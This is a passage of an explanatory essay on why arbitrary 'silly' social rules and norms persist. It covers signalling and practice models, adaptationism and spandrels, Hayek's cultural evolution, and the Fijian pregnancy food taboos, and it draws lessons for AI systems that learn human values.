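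This advantage was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods, and the groups with the silly rule earned significantly more only in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The difference in the sixth was no longer significant after a correction for making ten comparisons.

To check the explanation, the researchers took agents from different stages of training and put each in an empty room with a single object. Agents from the groups with two taboos were more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry and quicker to punish a rule-breaker. Among the 15 groups with one taboo, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 groups with two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance.

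The practice carried over so well partly because offenders changed colour in the same way whichever berry they had eaten. By contrast, objecting to a stranger's hat may give someone the nerve to confront other strangers, but it won't help them spot a forged invoice. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) examines whether people who watch others punish some violations pick up general rules about punishing and apply them to new violations. This would be a related kind of transfer, though the agents learned by punishing offenders themselves.

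The agents also all started as novices at the same time. Real groups always have novices, such as children, but these novices grow up among experienced enforcers. The experiment does not show how much a silly rule would help novices in that situation.

### Dropping one rule and dropping sixteen

Suppose a value learner advises a village with 20 rules that come up equally often. Four are important and 16 are silly, so the density of silly rules is 16/20, or 0.80. If the village drops one silly rule, the density falls to 15/19, or about 0.79, and if it drops all 16, the density falls to zero.

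The table shows what this means for villagers trying to estimate the share of their neighbours who would punish a violation, if the true share is 60%. The last column gives the typical error in an estimate based only on what a villager sees at ten important meetings.

| | Density | Meetings per important meeting | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 16 silly rules | 0.80 | 5 | 7 percentage points |
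| Drop one | 0.79 | 4.75 | 7 percentage points |
| Drop all 16 | 0 | 1 | 15 percentage points |

The village would lose almost nothing by dropping any one silly rule and keeping the rest, but a learner that considered each rule separately would be wrong to conclude that the village could drop all 16. Together, the rules help villagers keep track of enforcement. Each rule also matters more as the others disappear. Dropping the first removes 5% of the villagers' observations, while dropping the last removes 20% of those that remain.

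This can happen without anyone deciding to abolish the whole set. A village might drop one rule a year, or 16 households might each have an AI assistant that ignores a different rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignored drivers' silly rules would have the same effect as a fall in density. They also raise the opposite worry, that robots enforcing such rules might fix them in place and make them less useful as signals. When a machine objects to a coloured shirt, an onlooker learns nothing about whether the people nearby would object to a theft.

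The village could replace any of the 16 rules with another silly rule and lose nothing in the model, so the content of each rule is arbitrary even if having some silly rules is useful. It could also have too many silly rules. At a signalling cost of 0.02, a density of 0.80 is exactly the break-even point in the rough calculation above, and the village would gain by dropping a few, starting with the most burdensome.

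How long silly rules stay useful to the village also depends on which model describes it. If the rules help people judge whether others will punish, they remain useful as long as people's willingness to punish could change. If they mainly provide practice, the village may no longer need them once everyone has learned.

### Is this why silly rules exist?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that human societies are likely to develop silly rules "for good functional reasons". Their model doesn't establish this, because each simulated group has a fixed set of rules and never invents, copies or drops one. The model shows that silly rules could help a group under certain conditions, but this benefit is their selected effect only if it also explains why people adopted or kept them.

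Köster and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that higher payoffs in a simulation do not justify concluding that silly rules evolved for this reason. That conclusion would require evidence that the benefit to the group outweighs the advantage individuals gain by not taking part. They avoid this problem in their experiment by awarding points for punishing, and they leave open how such rewards arose among humans.

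They suggest that selection may act on the general habit of punishing whatever the group forbids, rather than on individual rules. But a group with that habit would enforce silly rules whether or not they helped. The silly rules could then be by-products of a useful habit, and any practice they provided would be an accidental benefit.

Silly rules may also be an easy way to show membership, which helps people recognise those they can cooperate with. Or people may copy useless customs from their elders along with the useful ones. Köster and colleagues think both explanations are partly true but doubt that they are enough. They argue that a society would do better with fewer rules that achieve nothing, so the large number of silly rules needs an explanation that gives them a more fundamental role.

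This argument assumes that something removes wasteful rules. In the 2018 model, silly rules help only when they place little burden on people, and people may never bother to abolish a rule that does so little harm. Silly rules could be common simply because they are easy to acquire and hardly worth removing.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) argues that much norm enforcement comes from a liking for the familiar. On this account, familiar behaviour makes people feel good and friendlier to whoever does it, while unexpected behaviour makes them uneasy and less friendly. If so, people could enforce almost any common habit to some extent, whether or not it helped the group.

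### Learning what is appropriate without asking why

If people will enforce almost any rule, enforcement is weak evidence that a rule serves a purpose. Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, develop this idea in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). In their theory, people mostly decide how to behave by answering three questions. What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? They answer from experience of what others do, approve of and condemn, much as a language model continues a text. They can do this without knowing what a norm is for.

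On Leibo and colleagues' account, the ways in which norms arise and persist "pose little constraint on their content". People can still care about that content. In seventeenth-century Russia, religious dissenters accepted persecution rather than make the sign of the cross with three fingers instead of two.

Leibo and colleagues therefore reject the idea that an AI system should look for a hidden objective that a whole society shares. They argue that societies contain real disagreements about values and hold together because norms and institutions keep those disagreements from escalating. In their view, an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each setting from the approval and disapproval it receives there. They suggest that users could correct the system directly or correct one another where it can observe them. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place in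 technical support, and the system can learn this without a theory of what jokes are for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had similarly proposed in 2018 that robots should learn to predict which actions a community will punish, whatever the content of its norms, and count the predicted punishment as a reason against those actions.

One argument for this approach is that people often can't explain practices that work. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, get most of their meat with bows they make themselves. Yet in a study that Leibo and colleagues cite, expert bow makers didn't know about some of the trade-offs in the design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". A learner that left out every step nobody could explain might make a bad bow.

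People can also agree on a norm while disagreeing about its purpose. Churchgoers and shop workers may both want shops closed on Sundays, and an AI system that settled on one purpose would be taking sides for no practical gain. The example of the 20 rules gives some further support, because a learner that kept every rule it saw people enforce would preserve the useful set without knowing it was useful.

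But such a learner would also keep harmful norms. Leibo and colleagues discuss these under the heading "pathological appropriateness". Women are asked more often than men to take on unrewarding tasks at work, and agree more often, in part because people regard this as appropriate. A norm against talking politics can prevent a quarrel at dinner, but it can also stop people from discovering how many others dislike an authoritarian government. Many people once considered slavery appropriate. The theory explains how harmful norms persist, but it gives a learner no reason to treat them differently from other norms.

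Outdated norms are a related problem. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) discusses systems that learn norms from texts such as children's stories. Stories from even ten years ago may contain ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion, and a robot trained on them could help those ideas persist. Learning from current sanctions, as Leibo and colleagues propose, would reduce the problem, but it would not help with a norm that people still enforce after its purpose has gone, like the rule about printing three copies.

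Having some idea of which norms serve a purpose also helps a learner predict which ones it will find elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that important rules tend to differ between places only when something causes the difference, while silly rules can differ for any reason or none. A learner that ignored this would overestimate the chance of finding the same dress code in another country and underestimate the chance of finding rules against speeding.

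Sanctions may be able to hold almost any rule in place, but that doesn't mean most norms lack a purpose, since useful rules could still last longer on average. Leibo and colleagues also describe norms as technologies that persist partly because they work, and suggest that some religious rules about food and hygiene lasted because they happened to protect people from disease.

Their theory also allows that in some roles it is appropriate to ask about a norm's purpose. They describe weighing costs and benefits as itself a norm among economists and managers, who may be criticized for skipping it. Similarly, a judge deciding whether a park's ban on vehicles applies to an ambulance might be expected to ask what the ban is for. An AI system learning from the judge would have to learn to ask that question too.

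## The charge of seeing purpose everywhere

People can usually think of a purpose for a rule, whether or not it has one. Biologists call the presumption behind such answers adaptationism, the view that traits exist because they are useful. The best-known attack on it is Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The title refers to Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best and that noses exist to hold up spectacles.

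Gould and Lewontin agree that natural selection is the most important cause of evolutionary change, but they object to one way biologists use it to explain traits. A biologist divides an animal into traits and explains each one as the best design for some job. When a trait seems badly designed, the biologist calls it a compromise that lets other traits do their jobs better. When an explanation fails, the biologist looks for another of the same kind. A trait with no job can go through this whole procedure without anyone noticing that it has none.

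### Parts that come with the whole

The mistake can begin with what gets counted as a separate trait. Gould and Lewontin describe the human chin as the product of two growth fields in the jaw, so someone who explains it as a part with its own purpose may be explaining the wrong thing. Similarly, many Europeans eat with the knife in the right hand and the fork in the left. Most people are right-handed and cutting takes more control than holding, so the knife goes in the right hand, which leaves the left for the fork. A learner that recorded these as two norms might look for a separate purpose for each.

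The spandrels of the title are tapering triangular spaces in St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. A dome that rests on four rounded arches leaves four such spaces. Artists filled each one with a mosaic of an evangelist, above a man who pours water from a pitcher into the narrow corner below. Gould and Lewontin argue that the spaces were a by-product of the dome's design, which the artists used so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold the pictures. Biologists now use "spandrel" for any such by-product.

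Norms can have spandrels too. Suppose a college seats its fellows at dinner by seniority, from the fireplace down to the door. The newest fellow then always sits by the door, although nobody chose that. Years later, the college asks whoever sits there to let in late guests. An observer who saw the newest fellow opening the door could easily conclude that the seating plan exists to give this chore to a junior.

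Gould and Lewontin think the anthropologist Michael Harner made this mistake in 1977 when he explained Aztec human sacrifice as a response to a shortage of meat. They suspect that the sacrifices had other causes and that people then made use of the bodies. Some facts count against the meat theory. The Aztecs ate only the limbs, which went only to people of high rank, who had enough food anyway. Many experts also doubt that protein was scarce.

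In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the term "exaptation" for features that are useful now but arose for another use or for none, like the seat by the door. They reserved "adaptation" for features that selection built for their current use. On one common account, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm, then helped them catch insects, and only later helped them fly. The black heron now also spreads its wings to shade shallow water, which lets it see fish.

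A feature's present use can mislead even careful researchers about its origin. Female spotted hyenas have an enlarged clitoris that looks like a penis, and clan members sniff each other's genitals when they meet. The zoologist Hans Kruuk could think of no other purpose for the organ and inferred that it had evolved for this ceremony. Gould and Vrba suggest instead that selection favoured large, dominant females with high levels of male sex hormones, which also enlarge the clitoris. In 1979, researchers found that female spotted hyenas had as much of these hormones in their blood as males did. Females of two related species, which lack the enlarged organ, had much less. Gould and Vrba admit that selection could instead have favoured the organ, with size and dominance as the by-products, but it bothers them that nobody had tested the hormone explanation earlier.

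Some biologists see no need for the word "exaptation". *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) argues that a change of use doesn't call for a separate term, and gives the example of penguins' wings, which selection has modified for swimming. Gould and Vrba allow for such later modification, so the disagreement is partly about wording. A learner can do without the word as long as it doesn't treat a norm's present use as proof of how the norm began.

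### A new story when the first one fails

In a study that Gould and Lewontin criticise, David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests three times, ten days apart, once before the females had laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy the first time, and to some extent their own mates, but were much less aggressive the other times. Barash attributed this to a male having more to lose from a rival before the eggs appear. But the males might have recognised the dummy. Barash could have checked by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs had appeared, but did not.

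When other researchers repeated the experiment with a related species, the males never attacked their mates after seeing the dummy. The researchers suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in that species, and concluded that both sets of results fitted evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin ask what good a theory is if no careful study could count against it.

A learner that can produce explanations quickly is especially prone to seeing purpose everywhere. Suppose it tests each explanation against the evidence, and a false one passes 5% of the time. If it tries ten unrelated false explanations of a norm that does nothing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 explanations, the chance is 92%. The learner can protect itself by counting its failed explanations and requiring stronger evidence as the count grows.

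Some anthropologists turned the presumption into a principle. *Functionalism in Sociology* quotes Bronislaw Malinowski's claim that every custom, object, idea and belief "fulfils some vital function". Merton objected that this should be researched, not assumed. He discussed Clyde Kluckhohn's suggestion that the useless buttons on a man's jacket sleeve have the function of preserving the familiar. Any custom that people are used to preserves the familiar, so this explanation can never fail. It also gives a learner no reason to keep the buttons rather than any other familiar custom.

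But people can also be too quick to dismiss a custom. Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, complains that calling the Hopi rain ceremonies a superstition is name-calling, because it doesn't explain why people hold them. His working assumption is that customs that last do more good than harm, either for the whole society or for a group powerful enough to keep them going. Even this may be too generous, since a custom like the ruinous weddings can last without doing anyone good.

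### What else could explain a norm

Chance alone can make a norm universal. Suppose ten workshops tie their bales with one of two equally good knots, and three of them use the left-handed one. Now and then a workshop closes, and its replacement copies the knot of a workshop picked at random. The share of left-handed knots is as likely to rise as to fall, so on average it stays at 30%. Eventually all ten workshops will use the same knot, and there is a 30% chance that it will be the left-handed one, because the average has to stay at 30%. An observer who arrived afterwards would see every workshop using the same knot, and might see a foreman scold anyone who tied the other one.

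Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, gives surnames in small villages in Wales and New England as a real but trivial example of drift. When a village had only a few founders, one early death could make a surname rare, even though the name didn't affect anyone's survival.

Drift also eliminates useful traits. Gould and Lewontin cite the finding from genetics that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of becoming established. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98% of the time. If norms are anything like this, most small improvements vanish before anyone notices them, and a group's lack of a norm is poor evidence that the norm wouldn't help.

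A norm can also spread because it accompanies a useful one. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Suppose a restaurant manual tells cooks to call "behind" and waiters to fold napkins into triangles. Restaurants that adopt the manual have fewer burns, keep their staff and stay open. Triangular napkins become common among the restaurants that survive, and a learner comparing restaurants would find that the napkins correlate with low injury rates. Unlike the spaces under a dome, the napkins aren't a necessary by-product, so a restaurant could drop them and keep the call.

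Separating the two is not always easy. Whitman suggests that false beliefs about nature may have survived because they came with useful religious practices. Hayek, whom Whitman quotes, thought that when people couldn't see a custom's benefits, they would keep it up only if some other strong belief supported it. If so, the belief helps sustain the custom, and a reformer who refuted the belief might end the custom too.

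In other cases, early events settle which of several options wins, and switching later is hard. Economists call this path dependence. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He thought this had locked in an inferior design, and cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout repaid the expense of retraining within about ten days of full-time work.

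Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the result, had probably been involved in them. They pointed to a more careful government test in 1956 that found no case for retraining typists. This is a strong objection to the claim that QWERTY is inferior, but it doesn't show that QWERTY is the best layout. People need a shared layout, and history still explains why they share this one. The same can happen in law, which Hayek said develops through court decisions as "a sort of one-way street", because judges who have followed precedent a long way in one direction often can't turn back, even when the results are clearly bad.

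The last rival explanation is that the powerful imposed the norm. Many medieval lords made their tenants grind grain at the lord's mill and pay for it. The lords enforced this rule because it brought in fees, and the fees helped to keep them powerful enough to enforce it. This is the feedback loop that Elster found missing from most functional explanations, so the rule was no accident, but its function was to enrich the lord. A learner that looked for a benefit to the village would soon find one, since a watermill saves a great deal of work, but the tenants could have used the mill without a ban on the alternatives.

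Rulers also impose norms that don't benefit them. Left-hand driving spread to India and Kenya under British rule, but driving on the left didn't help Britain conquer either country.

### The case for looking for purposes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to Gould and Lewontin that biologists can't do without adaptationist reasoning, because it is a form of reverse engineering. An archaeologist who digs up an unfamiliar machine asks what each part was for, and often finds out that way. Dennett also pointed out that the builders of St Mark's could have supported the dome in other ways. He argued that they may have chosen spandrels, the curved triangles beneath it, because the shape suited mosaics, in which case the spandrels had a purpose too.

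Whoever is right about the cathedral, this reply shows that "it's only a by-product" is also a hypothesis. To establish that the folded napkins are only a by-product, someone has to check that the folding doesn't help. Defenders of adaptationism add that every scientific hypothesis starts as a story, so the mistake is accepting stories on thin evidence. Many of them use a much stricter test than plausibility. They look for "special design", meaning that a trait does a job so precisely and efficiently that luck is a poor explanation.

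It is harder to apply to norms. People elaborate ceremonies for their own sake, so a norm can be intricate and precise without achieving anything. A good fit can also mislead us about which came first. The evangelists fit their spaces beautifully, which is good evidence that the artists designed the pictures for the spaces but little evidence of why the spaces are there.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith clarified the dispute in 2001 by separating three kinds of adaptationism. In Bagg's summary in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, the empirical kind is about how common adaptations are, the explanatory kind about how important they are, and the methodological kind about how often researchers should look for them. Someone could hold any one of these views and reject the others. For instance, they might believe that most norms do nothing and still think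 it wise to begin by asking what a norm does.

A value learner should not adopt the empirical kind as a premise, because it would then have decided about each norm before examining it. The explanatory kind is less dangerous but not much use, because even if the norms with functions are the most important ones to understand, that doesn't help the learner identify them. The methodological kind is reasonably safe, as long as the learner looks just as hard for rival explanations and can conclude that a norm has no function.

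Bagg argues that even if every social practice worth studying were an adaptation, social scientists would gain little from being told to look for adaptations. A biologist who studies an animal's behaviour can start from a few needs, such as finding food, avoiding predators and attracting mates. But a custom might spread because it feeds people, wins wars, brings prestige or is already common, among many other reasons, and these often conflict. Experiments are seldom possible, since researchers cannot, for example, assign religions to people at random. Bagg concludes that the hard part is choosing between hypotheses, since "generating hypotheses is not typically the problem in social science and history".

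Part of this argument is that social scientists know their own customs well and have already thought of most of the explanations. That is less true of a learner that meets an unfamiliar craft. If it asks what smoking an arrow shaft might do, it will probably think of shooting smoked and unsmoked arrows to compare them, which is an easy and informative test. Looking for a purpose is most useful when the possible effect is physical and easy to check. It helps least with customs that might affect prestige or loyalty, where a learner can invent a plausible purpose for almost anything.

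### Do surviving rules carry knowledge?

Friedrich Hayek gave an influential reason to trust rules whose purpose nobody can state. In his account, groups adopt different rules, often without understanding them. The groups with better rules tend to grow, and other groups copy them. The rules that survive therefore draw on more experience than any one person has. Hayek concluded that anyone who tries to improve such rules must "take for granted much that we do not understand". This resembles Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence until one knows why someone put it up.

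Critics have accused Hayek of reasoning like Dr Pangloss, as if whatever survives must be good. Whitman defends Hayek by citing denials from Hayek's books. In one, Hayek says he does not claim that what survives cultural evolution is good, any more than he claims that cockroaches have moral value because they have lasted. In another, he says that legislators must sometimes correct judge-made law, including whole sections of it.

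Whitman also argues that a theory of cultural evolution doesn't require the Panglossian conclusion, because even biological evolution doesn't produce the best possible designs. It would do so reliably only with unlimited time and an unchanging environment. One species of gannet lays a single egg although it could raise two chicks, and a related gannet in similar conditions lays two. The first species may not have adapted to a change in its environment, or the chick carrying the useful mutation may have died by chance.

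In *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?* (2002), Denis replied that the passages Whitman cites confirm the charge when read in context. Denis links Hayek's preference for leaving markets alone to a mistaken belief that selection works on groups. The dispute is partly about what Hayek meant. That matters little for a value learner, which must estimate how strongly a rule's survival indicates that the rule is useful.

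How strongly a rule's survival suggests that it is useful depends on how quickly useless rules disappear. Suppose half of all new rules are useful, and 95% of the useful ones survive each decade. If 90% of the useless ones also survive each decade, then 57% of the rules that last 50 years are useful, hardly more than at the start. If only 60% of the useless ones survive each decade, the figure is 91%. Hayek's argument is therefore strongest for rules that people would drop quickly if they failed, such as a method of storing grain, and weak for a harmless ritual that nobody has much reason to abolish.

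"Useful" here can only mean useful for the rule's own survival, which, as with the harmful remedies, need not help people. Bagg's example is conquest. If weapons and hierarchical states help societies win wars, they will spread without making anyone's life better, because societies that lack them will either lose or copy them.

Whitman adds that a norm has to get through two filters. People must find it appealing enough to adopt, which Whitman calls psychological selection, and the people who adopt it must not die out, which is environmental selection. For an AI learning values, a norm that has passed the first filter is some evidence of what people like, even if it has no other use. A norm that lasts because its followers had more children or better weapons may be only weak evidence of what any of them wanted.

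### When selection weakens

The economist Robin Hanson argues in recent essays that selection on the broadest norms, such as those about marriage and children, has become weak. There used to be many separate cultures, and war, famine and disease destroyed some of those whose norms served them badly. Now cultures copy one another until they are much alike, and peace and wealth keep nearly all of them going. Norms also change faster than before, partly because activists campaign to change them. Hanson expects these broad norms to get steadily worse at keeping societies going, and points to falling birth rates as the main sign. Hanson is less worried about the customs of business firms, because there are many firms and badly run ones still fail.

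Hanson calls this cultural drift, but uses "drift" more broadly than biologists do, to cover any change that selection doesn't steer, including deliberate reform as well as chance in copying. Whitman raised a related possibility in 1998. If selection works on whole groups and the entire world has become one community, only one group is left, and drift "could be quite dramatic".

If Hanson is right, a recent norm's survival is weaker evidence that it serves a purpose. In the rules example, the share of useful rules among the survivors would fall from 91% towards 57%. A learner might instead trust norms that became established before selection weakened, although those norms survived under conditions that have since changed, and some survived because they helped groups win wars.

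The fall in European birth rates after industrialisation, which Whitman discusses, is also a disputable example for a value learner. If daughters had inherited their mothers' preference for large or small families, large families should have become more common, because women who wanted them had more daughters. Instead, women learned from others to prefer smaller families, and the preference spread because it appealed to them. This is a failure in reproductive terms, but if women had fewer children because they wanted fewer, a learner that tried to reverse the trend would be replacing their values with the goal of reproduction. Hanson could reply that people also want their societies to have a future, and may not see the combined effect of their separate choices.

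### Defining human values by their evolution

Some researchers have proposed that AI systems should learn values from what evolution made people want. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested in 2016 that human values combine emotional systems shared with other mammals, human reasoning, and thousands of years of social and cultural development. Researchers who take this approach can mostly avoid inventing stories about the past, because they can compare the brains and emotions of living animals without knowing why selection favoured those traits. But the approach helps least with norms, such as an office's rule that staff wear ties, because norms belong mainly to the cultural part, which studying other mammals won't explain.

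Dearnaley makes a bolder proposal in an internet forum post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*. It is an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. Dearnaley finds this too vague and instead defines human values as evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. These include a liking for parks, seashores and mild weather, and a sense of fairness that helps people live together. Under this definition, some outcomes have a clear ranking, with human extinction near the bottom, but many others are unranked.

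Dearnaley concedes that much of current evolutionary psychology consists of plausible but untested hypotheses, and leaves the testing to future research, much of which AI systems would do. But Dearnaley's definition of a value assumes the empirical kind of adaptationism, because it counts only adaptations. Whitman lists art and literature among the things people care about that may add nothing to reproduction, and Gould and Vrba think that most of what the brain now does to help people survive is exaptation. If the love of novels is a by-product of a brain that evolved for other reasons, then it isn't a human value on Dearnaley's definition, which seems absurd. Dearnaley could widen the definition to include anything that an evolved brain wants, but then the history of selection would no longer determine what counts as a value.

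The post also moves from what is adaptive to what people ought to do. Dearnaley argues that giving moral weight to AI systems is maladaptive, and predicts that humans who had evolved alongside well-aligned AI would see it as a mistake. No such humans exist, so this is a plausible story of the kind that Gould and Lewontin distrusted. Dearnaley presents the conclusion as practical advice rather than a moral claim, and separately argues that granting rights to badly aligned AI systems could endanger humanity.

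Dearnaley recognises that some evolved preferences no longer serve people well. A taste for sugar and fat suited hunter-gatherers but now contributes to diabetes and heart disease. An AI system would need to know whether to respect that taste, and Dearnaley admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this. Dearnaley falls back on asking what people would want if they knew more and were "more evolved", which is close to the proposal the post was meant to replace.

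One commenter objects that evolved values include tribalism and a desire for dominance, while concern for everyone is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley answers in the post that fairness applies to every member of a society, and that trade has made the whole world one society. But this extension of fairness to the whole world came from history and culture, not from evolution among small bands of hunter-gatherers.

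Even if the definition were sound, it would settle little about particular norms. Dearnaley expects different societies to develop different rules that are all compatible with the same evolved preferences. A learner could know that people evolved to avoid being burned and still not know whether calling "behind" in a kitchen prevents burns.

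## What evidence can separate function from accident

### Why survival is weak evidence

The survival of an old norm is one piece of evidence about whether it has a function. To weigh that evidence, a learner needs to compare how likely the norm was to last if it has a function with how likely it was to last if it has none. The first probability divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 means the finding is three times as likely if the norm has a function. A ratio of 1 means the finding makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against a function.

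In the example of rules that last 50 years, used to weigh Hayek's argument, the ratio is about 10 if 60% of useless rules survive each decade and about 1.3 if 90% do.

Punishment makes a rule's survival weaker evidence that the rule serves a purpose. In 1992, a mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. In its simplest form, the argument compares the effort of obeying a rule, *c*, with the punishment for breaking it, *p*. Each person does better by obeying whenever *p* is greater than *c*. The rule's benefit to the group hardly affects this choice, because one person's obedience barely changes that benefit. The comparison is therefore the same for a rule that prevents floods, a rule that does nothing and a rule that makes everyone slightly ill.

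Punishing takes effort too, and people might leave it to others. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* (Stanford, 2019) explains Boyd's answer, which is that people also punish those who fail to punish. Boyd and Hayek both hold that competition between groups removes bad norms, but this is slow, so at any moment a group may have norms of every kind.

Stanford describes a way to test how closely customs follow their usefulness. If customs lasted only while they were useful, a people's customs should depend on its present circumstances and very little on its ancestors. Studies of related cultures have found that ancestry strongly affects many customs, even where local conditions seem to favour something else. This influence eventually fades, so a custom's survival is still some evidence that it is useful. That evidence is strongest for a burdensome practice that nobody enforces, since people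 were free to give it up.

### Measuring what a norm does

A more direct approach is to measure whether people who follow a norm fare better. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, did this for food taboos in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The villagers get most of their protein from reef fish, some of which carry ciguatera toxins. The toxins build up along the food chain, so large predatory fish tend to be the most dangerous. Of 60 adults chosen at random, 58% had suffered fish poisoning at least once. The toxins can also harm a foetus and pass into breast milk.

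Henrich and Henrich gave women a list of 17 foods and asked which ones a pregnant or breastfeeding woman must avoid. For pregnancy, more than 87% of the women named each of the five toxic kinds of seafood on the list (rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle). No other food reached 40%. The researchers then took detailed histories from 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, and calculated how often the women had had fish poisoning at different times in their adult lives.

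| Period | Poisonings per woman per year | Compared with other times |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 | – |
| Pregnant | 0.043 | 39% lower |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% lower |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% lower |

The figure for the last 28 weeks of pregnancy is more informative because many of the women feel sick in the first three months and can't bear the smell of any fish, which would protect them with or without a taboo. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos explain the whole difference, they prevent roughly one poisoning for every four women.

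Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something other than the taboos could also lower the rate of poisoning during pregnancy or breastfeeding. Nearly every woman keeps the main taboos, so they had no group of women who ignored them for comparison. They reply that breastfeeding women need more food and often crave fish, yet suffer the least poisoning. But women also relax the taboos on shark and turtle while breastfeeding, so poisoning is rarest when the taboos are weaker than in pregnancy. Henrich and Henrich suggest that a woman's resistance to toxins recovers after pregnancy and that shark and turtle are less toxic than the other three taboo foods. They admit that they thought of these explanations after seeing the results.

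Even if the taboos do reduce poisoning, that might not be why they exist. *Food taboos*, a survey of such rules in several societies, reports that some in Papua New Guinea seem to protect people from hazards, while others reserve certain foods for one section of society. Moray eels and turtles are prized foods on Yasawa, so a rule that kept the best seafood for men would also reduce poisoning among women. This explanation fits less well than protection does, because women are allowed to eat these foods for most of their lives, but the poisoning rates alone could not rule it out.

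The protection is the taboos' selected effect only if it helped keep them in place. Henrich and Henrich found part of the necessary feedback loop. Most women learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and almost a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5% mentioned their own experience. If wise women tend to have better habits than other women, copying them would correct mistakes that arise as mothers teach daughters. Henrich and Henrich show whom women copy, but they assume that the women being copied have better habits.

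Some of the taboos offer no protection. A minority of women also avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic. Villagers see these eels as similar to moray eels, and Henrich and Henrich suspect that women who had heard conflicting advice generalized from morays to freshwater eels. In support of this, women who avoided freshwater eels agreed with the majority on 87% of the other foods, compared with 93% for the rest. Another minority avoided octopus, perhaps because people are wary of eating animals they cannot easily classify. In one survey, 44% of villagers counted octopus and squid as fish and 39% as some other kind of animal.

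A learner that measured only the whole set of taboos would find a benefit and might preserve the rule about freshwater eels along with the rule about moray eels. It would make a larger mistake if it concluded that pregnancy taboos in general are protective. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* found that taboos helped keep fish from young children in fishing households in eastern Indonesia. In the wet season, 32% of mothers ate fish when their child did not.

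### What people say about their customs

Asking people why they follow a norm is easier than measuring its effects, but people often can't say how a practice works. Henrich and Henrich give the example of Native American peoples who cook maize with ash, lime or lye. These alkalis release niacin, a vitamin the body can't otherwise get from the grain, and so prevent the disease pellagra. Nobody knew that niacin prevented pellagra until the 1930s. A cook might correctly explain that ash softens the husks without mentioning that it prevents pellagra, which is its most important effect.

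When a practice is causally opaque in this way, how well or how confidently people explain it is weak evidence of whether it has a function. *Restricting diet for perceived health benefit* reports that women in rural Cambodia gave the mother's health as the reason for 69% of the foods they avoided around childbirth, and tradition for only 4%. But women also offer health reasons for taboos without known benefits. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* describes women in South Africa who blamed ringworm and other childhood illnesses on fish, potatoes and peaches that mothers had eaten during pregnancy. Some believed they had seen the consequences themselves, although no study had established a link.

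Although these reasons do little to show that avoiding peaches protects a baby, they are good evidence that the women want healthy babies. A value learner can then ask whether the taboo serves that aim.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of an experiment on how far people can improve a practice they don't understand, carried out in Lille, Lyon and Gothenburg. Participants try to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the centre and whether the wheel starts balanced or top-heavy. Each person has five attempts, then passes the last two arrangements and their results to the next person in a chain of five.

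In the Lille experiment, published in 2019, the wheel's average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour after the first person's turn to 146 after the fifth person's. The maximum was about 154. But the participants' scores on a test of how the wheel worked stayed at about 4.5 out of 10. The Lille team concluded that a technology can improve over generations without anyone understanding it better.

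In other chains, people passed on a written theory. Many of these theories covered only one of the two factors. People who inherited such a theory tried a narrower range of arrangements and understood the other factor less well than people who inherited no theory.

Both later teams criticised the test. It asked which of two wheels would be faster and offered "no difference" as an answer, although it was never correct. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that participants may have assumed each answer would be right about a third of the time, and so lost marks however well they understood the wheels. The Lyon team wrote new tests without that option and found that understanding rose along with speed.

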